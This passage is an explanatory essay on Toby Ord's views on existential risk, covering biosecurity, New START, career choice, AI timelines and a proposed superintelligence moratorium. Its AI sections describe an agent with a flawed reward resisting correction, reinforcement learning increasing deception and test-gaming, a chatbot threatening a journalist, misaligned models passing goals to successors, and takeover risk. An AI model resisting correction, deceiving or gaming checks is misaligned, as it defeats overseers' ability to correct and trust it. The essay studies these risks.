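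Ord was more guarded about policy in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said it is easy to create policy that does harm, and even easier for an academic to recommend something no government could carry out. Most of the book's recommendations are therefore for research, especially on the most extreme versions of threats that scientists have studied mainly in their usual form.

Ord's firmest proposals were about biology. He wanted all companies that make DNA to order to check whether customers are asking for a dangerous pathogen, under regulation if necessary. Only some companies do this. He also wanted laboratories at the highest security level to be more open about accidents. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from one in Britain through a leaking pipe. The government renewed the laboratory's licence, and two weeks later the virus leaked out again. Ord would allow the most dangerous research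 only at a security level from which nothing has ever escaped.

The most concrete request in Perry's episode was to renew New START, a 2010 treaty that, according to Reuters, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It was due to expire in February 2021, and Ord called it "crazy" that neither government seemed to plan a renewal. *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reported that they extended it two days before the deadline. Five years was the longest extension the treaty allowed, according to *Statement from Executive Director Daryl G. Kimball* (Kimball, 2021). There is no sign that Ord's book influenced the extension, since President Biden's administration had sought it soon after taking office.

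New START therefore ended for good on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that this left the two countries without a shared limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits for a time, but Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the UN Secretary-General was still urging the two governments to negotiate a successor, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for nuclear disarmament efforts* (2026).

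### Why he advised against opposing technology

Perry suggested that trying to slow the growth of humanity's power would not work, and that people should focus on increasing its wisdom instead. Ord agreed. He said humanity could develop new technology more carefully if it were a single player, but it consists of rival countries, and if one holds back, the others may go ahead and create much the same risk.

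Ord also had a tactical reason for not arguing against technological progress. Very few people were working to protect the long-term future in 2020, and he thought that making this argument would be a poor use of their time and would probably annoy the people they needed to persuade.

This advice is narrower than it sounds. Ord did object to one particular line of research, making viruses more dangerous in the laboratories that existed. The argument about rival countries applies to one country stopping alone, and it is much weaker against an agreement that binds all of them. Ord recommended international institutions for cases like this, where everyone would accept a sacrifice if everyone else did. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he raised the possibility of governments outlawing advanced AI agents. The tactical argument depends on how many people are concerned, and that number can grow.

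### Career advice by profession

Perry's episode contains almost no career advice beyond the suggestion that technical people enter government. Most of it comes from the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, who asked what listeners in their twenties should do. Ord's answer depended on what they had studied:

- Biologists should consider working on engineered pandemics.
- Computer scientists and mathematicians should consider aligning artificial general intelligence with human values.
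- Philosophers should consider existential risk as a whole.
- Earth and atmospheric scientists should consider extreme climate change.
- Economists could help in several of these areas.

Ord suggested that people already established in government use the positions they had. A treasury official could try to lower the discount rate in the official handbook, which would give later benefits more weight. Others could work on biosecurity or diplomacy. He most wanted respected people to start discussing humanity's future openly, so that the subject would seem less outlandish. He added that someone whose views people don't respect might do more harm than good by bringing it up.

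Ord saw the environmental movement as a reason to think such conversations could work. He told Perry that hardly anyone in the 1950s regarded the environment as a moral question. Yet within ten years of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, all but one of the English-speaking countries had a cabinet-level post for it. He was less sure about symbolic reforms. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who has no binding power and, as far as Ord knew, spent no time on risks to humanity. He could not tell whether such a post was a first step towards something stronger or a way for governments to say they had dealt with the issue.

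Everyone else could donate to fund other people's work. Ord thought donors had neglected existential risk factors, such as war between great powers. But he admitted he didn't know which organisation was best at preventing such a war, and said he should find out.

### Why the biggest risk may not be the best career

Although AI tops Ord's table of existential risks, he did not advise everyone to work on it. He encouraged philosophers to study existential risk as a whole because he thought only "a couple of people" in the world did so full-time, while AI alignment already had dozens.

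The book has a method for making this kind of comparison. It estimates the value of extra work on a problem by multiplying three factors. Importance is the value of solving the problem, which for an existential risk is roughly its share of the total risk. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is high when few people work on the problem, because one more person is then a larger percentage increase. If $R$ is the size of the risk, $t$ its tractability and $n$ the number of people already working on it, an extra worker reduces the risk by about

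$$R \times t \times \frac{1}{n}.$$

In an invented example, risk A is 9% and has 300 people working on it, while risk B is 3% and has 100. The two are equally tractable, and adding 10% more people to either removes about 1% of that risk, so $t$ is 0.1. Each new person adds less as the field grows.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 9% | 3% |
| People already working on it | 300 | 100 |
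| Increase in staff from one more person | 0.33% | 1% |
| Reduction in risk from one more person | 0.003 percentage points | 0.003 percentage points |

Risk A is three times as large as risk B, but an extra worker does the same amount of good on either one. If B were twice as tractable, it would be the better choice.

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is also three times his estimate for engineered pandemics. On this model, if the two risks are equally tractable, a new worker would do more good working on AI risk only if fewer than three times as many people already work on it as on engineered pandemics. Ord didn't tell Wiblin how many people work on pandemics, so the interview doesn't settle which career is better.

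The book's principle of proportionality follows from the same formula. An extra worker does equal good on any risk when $R/n$ is the same for all of them, which happens when staff numbers are proportional to the risks. On Ord's table, about 530 of every 1,000 people would work on AI, 175 on engineered pandemics and five on nuclear war. If the AI risk were 2%, its share would fall to about 180. Under this principle, individuals should work on whichever risk is furthest below its ideal share of workers.

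Ord applies this rule to risks that are equally tractable, or where nobody knows which is more tractable. He makes little attempt to find out whether they differ, which is a serious gap. Biosecurity already had some well-understood measures in 2020, such as DNA screening, while nobody knew what would solve alignment. That could make an extra biologist more useful than an extra alignment researcher, although alignment is a young field and may have easy discoveries left.

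Five people in a thousand also seems too few for nuclear war, because the table leaves out how war makes other dangers worse. The book gives extra priority to risks that could come soon, unfold suddenly or arrive without smaller disasters first as a warning, but it has no rule for combining these factors with the formula.

Neglectedness can also change quickly. Ord reported in 2024 that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. If nobody replaced that money and everything else stayed the same, each remaining pound would be about 1.8 times as valuable by the formula.

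The formula leaves out a person's own skills and alternatives, which also matter. A good virologist who retrains as a mediocre programmer to work on a larger risk may achieve less than by staying in virology. Ord's advice allows for this by starting from what people already know.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's career change in 2026 fits Ord's advice to mathematicians, though there is no evidence that Ord influenced it. At a press conference after winning the Fields Medal, Tsimerman said he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He considers AI safety the most important question of our time, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026). Gowers gives a second reason besides Tsimerman's fear of AI, which is that he saw little future for the kind of mathematical research he enjoyed, and this made it easier to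 leave.

In September, Tsimerman became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it has an initial US$10 million and plans to bring up to 30 mathematicians to the San Francisco area for a semester. That group would be roughly the size of the whole alignment field as Ord described it in 2020. Tsimerman argues in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answers.

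Gowers, who sits on the institute's advisory panel, points out that if mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He is multiplying a small probability by a large number, much like the argument Ord distrusted, but he counts only people already alive. It is unknown whether mathematicians could reduce the risk by that much. Gowers says Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term. In 2020 Ord had advised against trying to slow technology down.

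## How Ord's views changed from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, almost four years after the book came out, Ord gave a talk called *The Precipice Revisited* on how the risks had changed. He thought the existential risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. With such coarse rounding, the risk from AI could double without changing its entry in the table.

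The news on climate was good for two reasons. Many of the direst predictions assumed very high emissions, and by 2024 the world was clearly on a lower path. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, from a range of 1.5–4.5°C that had barely changed in forty years. Although the bottom of the range rose, Ord counted the change as a reduction in existential risk because most of that risk lay in the extreme cases at the top.

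Ord had written in The Precipice that a war between great powers this decade seemed "almost unthinkable". Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought nuclear powers closer to such a war than he had expected. He also thought that warhead stockpiles, which had fallen since 1986, would probably start to rise. He had kept his estimate of the risk from nuclear war low partly because nobody knew how a war with the existing arsenals could cause extinction, and much larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

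The response to Covid gave reasons for both hope and concern. Scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least two. But Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on viruses continued much as before. Ord also worried that language models would teach would-be attackers to make germs. He was most hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as waste water, because both work against unknown germs without helping attackers.

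### From game-playing agents to language models, and back

When Ord wrote the book, the leading work towards AGI used programs like AlphaGo, which learned by reinforcement to beat an opponent at a game whatever the opponent did. Such a program fits the book's scenario well, in which an agent with a slightly wrong reward resists correction. By 2024 language models had become the leading approach. They learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and they are not inherently agents, so Ord said the scenario no longer directly applied. A company might build AGI that wasn't an agent and use it to help make agents safe.

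Language models had also been trained on something like a trillion words, much of it written by people judging one another's behaviour. The game-playing programs had no information about human values, and nobody knew how to provide it. Ord thought the remaining problem was to make a system care about values it already knew.

Ord described two other changes. Competition had spread from a few research labs to some of the world's largest companies. In 2023 Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to compete with Google in search, releasing a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist. Google responded by merging its two AI labs. Ord feared that companies like these understood the dangers less well than the labs did and would make it harder for the labs to stop. Governments had also started to act. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year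 later 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit. Ord called the competition bad, the government action good and the effect of language models mixed.

In May 2025 Wiblin asked him, for 80,000 Hours, whether his one-in-ten estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord said. He called it a gift that AI had turned out to imitate people rather than be an agent by default. He added that this kind of luck had affected safety more than any deliberate effort had.

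Companies were already giving up some of that luck by returning to reinforcement learning. 80,000 Hours listed this return, and a resulting increase in deception, among the subjects of the same interview. Developers using this method give a language model tasks with answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests, and reinforce whatever the model did when it succeeded. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin dates the breakthrough to the end of 2025, when programmers found they could let a model work unsupervised on a large project. By mid-2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

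This brings back part of the book's scenario. A system rewarded for passing a test may learn to pass it in ways its makers never intended, and such systems now work towards goals for hours at a time. Ord would have been less worried in 2020 by advanced AI that only answered questions, but today's systems do more than that. However, a 2026 agent still starts with a broad knowledge of human values and mostly reasons in English that people can read. In July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord described this readable reasoning as "manna from heaven" for people who care about safety.

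### What the old calculation gives now

Ord's 10% was the product of a 50% chance that AI would surpass humanity this century and a 20% chance that people would then lose control. He has clearly changed his mind about the 50%. In 2026 he forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2038, and about a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He therefore now puts the same odds on twelve years as he put on a whole century in 2020, for a threshold that is at least as demanding.

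Ord seems not to have published a new figure for the risk, so the arithmetic here is not his. If AGI this century is nearly certain and the 20% still holds, the risk is

$$1.0 \times 0.2 = 0.2.$$

Using the 90% that his own forecast implies gives 18%. Either number would raise the total in the book's table from one in six to about one in four if the other rows stayed the same.

For the AI risk to stay at 10%, developments since 2020 would, on balance, have to have cut the chance of losing control from 20% to about 11%. This is possible, since Ord could not count on models that encode knowledge of human values, reasoning that people can read, or government attention to AI when he wrote the book. But racing and the return to agents raise the risk, and nobody has measured the net effect.

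An early arrival would also leave less time to prepare. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose, for illustration, that people would have a 30% chance of losing control if it did. The chance of losing control after a later arrival would then have to be below 6% to keep the overall risk at 10%. That requires quite a lot of optimism about later arrivals.

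### Why Ord thinks timelines should be broad

In a March 2026 essay, Ord argued that people should adopt "broad" AI timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. He gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. He told 80,000 Hours that "We don't know" is the best short summary.

One of his reasons is that well-informed people from many fields still disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think most of the others are wrong, though each of them may know something the forecaster doesn't. Careful forecasters are also unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario and is famous for expecting AI soon, gave it a 10% chance of arriving within nine months, even odds within four years and a 10% chance of taking more than fourteen years, so his late date is nearly twenty times as far away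 as his early one.

The trends don't show when AGI will arrive either. The length of task that AI can handle has grown very steadily, but nobody knows what length would amount to AGI. Part of the recent growth in computing power came from chip factories switching from phone chips to AI chips, which they can do only once. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Ord said that an AI learning to run a café this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

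Wiblin doubted how much the wide forecasts prove. He argued that people who model a fast takeoff in detail may add the long tail as an afterthought. A date after 2050 could also mean that AGI is technically hard, or that a war destroys civilisation first, and these call for very different plans. Both objections are fair, and a wide guess is not in itself evidence that AGI could be far off. Ord mainly replied that planners need to know when such AI will exist, whatever delays it, so a forecast should include the chance that governments ban it.

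Ord insisted that a minister shouldn't use uncertainty as a reason to pick whichever date is convenient. If some experts say a volcano may erupt within a year and others say within ten, the town below needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

### What the dates mean for careers

Suppose a project takes several years to pay off, and there is a chance $p$ that transformative AI arrives first and makes it useless. The project keeps $1-p$ of its value, so it beats a quick alternative if it would otherwise be more than

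$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as valuable. With Ord's 20% for the next five years, a five-year project has to be only 1.25 times as good. Many are far better than that, because organisations and research fields grow. Giving What We Can took 17 years to reach 10,000 members. AI governance was barely an idea when Ord first heard of it about ten years ago, and governments now compete for its specialists. The same reasoning favours slow research, such as Yoshua Bengio's attempt to find a fundamentally different approach to alignment. If governments ever agree to delay superintelligence, they will want a safer alternative to be ready.

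Ord still thinks people should replace about half of the plans that would produce results in the 2030s with quicker ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had replied to the essay that most people should focus on short timelines because fewer people are working on them, the problems are more concrete, and AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. He put a 50% chance on AI fully automating AI research within five years. Ord agreed with nearly all of this, but not as advice for everybody, because someone who could hold a senior government post by 2035 has different options from a theorist who can switch projects next week.

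Forecasts have changed since then. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), recorded in late July, Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence was probably only a few years away. In November his group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. That same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a longer estimate in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published.

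| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, even a project that pays off at the start of 2028 must be 1.5 to 3 times as valuable as one that pays off immediately. Starting a doctorate or a new research field would make sense mainly as insurance. But the group assumes there will be no large deliberate slowdown when it predicts that AI will replace the best AI researchers in 2027. Helping to bring about a slowdown would therefore also restore the value of slower work.

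According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". On that view, preventing a takeover in those years is more urgent than almost everything else, because no later project would succeed after one.

Erdil's median for full automation is close to Ord's for transformative AI and supports much the same mix of quick and slow projects. But Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion within little more than two years, while Ord gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within three. Although these events differ somewhat, Erdil, who has a reputation for long timelines, may have at least as much reason as Ord to prepare for an early arrival.

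### AI that improves AI

Much of the disagreement over dates is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. When Wiblin asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, Ord answered "No", then explained that he thought it unlikely but credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI.

Ord contrasted this with a scenario Eliezer Yudkowsky developed around 2000, in which a program repeatedly rewrites its own code and surpasses people before they can react. At AI companies in 2026, AI is taking over a growing share of the work from thousands of human researchers. Ord finds this somewhat safer because people can watch and step in. He also doubts that progress will be as fast as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Even instant programming might not bring AGI much closer if the hard part is deciding what to try, and in July he saw little evidence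 that AI could do that. Progress might also flatten out as systems become more complex. He cited his colleague Tom Davidson's guess that AI would make about five years of progress in one year and then start to level off.

His doubt about research ability looks weaker after the autumn. The AI Futures Project's main reason for its new dates was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This doesn't settle whether the speed-up will last, but Ord thinks even a temporary one would be dangerous, for four reasons:

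- AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment or governance, so people would be less prepared for each new level of AI.
- A misaligned model that helps to design its successor could pass its own goals on.
- Society could miss the weaker versions, whose smaller failures would have taught it what to regulate.
- A company with a one-year lead could end up about five years ahead, which encourages racing and concentrates power.

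Each of these would raise the chance of losing control, the number that has to fall for the old one in ten to survive.

### A ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China

Ord signed the open letter of 2023 that asked for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and later a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers "moratorium" because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium lasts until people decide to lift it. He would want the evidence of safety to meet the normal standard for imposing a risk on strangers, and at least half of the world's people to be in favour. Even a 1% chance of extinction, he pointed out, means 80 million deaths on average, more than in the Second World War. (He chose the 1% for the sake of argument, and it is not his estimate.)

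Ord doesn't know what limit a ban should set. It could be a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how fast they grow each year, or a cap on the computing power that companies use to automate AI research. Wiblin worried that chips would pile up during a ban while rivals stayed just below the limit, ready to race once the ban ended. Ord answered that governments could also restrict advanced chipmaking machines, which come from a single company, ASML. He thinks a ban would probably get easier to keep as investors moved on, but he accepts that it could get harder.

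A ban would need both the United States and China, and Ord thinks an agreement is possible once the danger becomes obvious. He compared this to Covid, when he followed the early data and decided to cancel his American book tour about two weeks before anyone would have had to. By the end of those two weeks, seeing the need to cancel took no foresight. He also thinks racing to superintelligence first is a poor strategy, because if the United States were close to a system that could disarm China, China would have a strong reason to threaten nuclear war before the system was finished.

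Ord said that many of the people who think the two countries probably couldn't verify each other's compliance have considered the problem for less than a day. During the Cold War, he said, the superpowers came up with the idea of sawing bombers in half and pulling the halves apart where spy planes could see them. He suggested that each country could bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test the other's chips and destroy them all, which would work even if neither knew how many the other had. But the sacrifice would be unequal. If one side had ten million chips and the other three million, destroying a million each would increase the larger side's advantage from 3.3 to 4.5 times.

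The larger difficulty is that Ord's argument depends on AI progressing gradually enough for leaders to see alarming systems before uncontrollable ones. He concedes that self-improvement could skip those stages, in which case a treaty would be most needed but also hardest to get.

Ord would like companies to agree not to develop models whose reasoning people can't read, a smaller ban that might come sooner. According to Wiblin, no company has gone far in developing such models, so none would lose much by agreeing. Ord thinks moral pressure could help to maintain the ban, as it has with human cloning, which most scientists don't want to attempt.

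In 2020 Ord advised against opposing technological progress, partly because rival countries would continue anyway. He was speaking of technology in general, and a ban on superintelligence would stop only one kind, so he hasn't completely reversed his view. But he is now much more hopeful that rivals would hold back together. He also told Wiblin that he had wondered about a moratorium on self-improving AI about fifteen years earlier, when the idea was too far outside normal debate to make progress.
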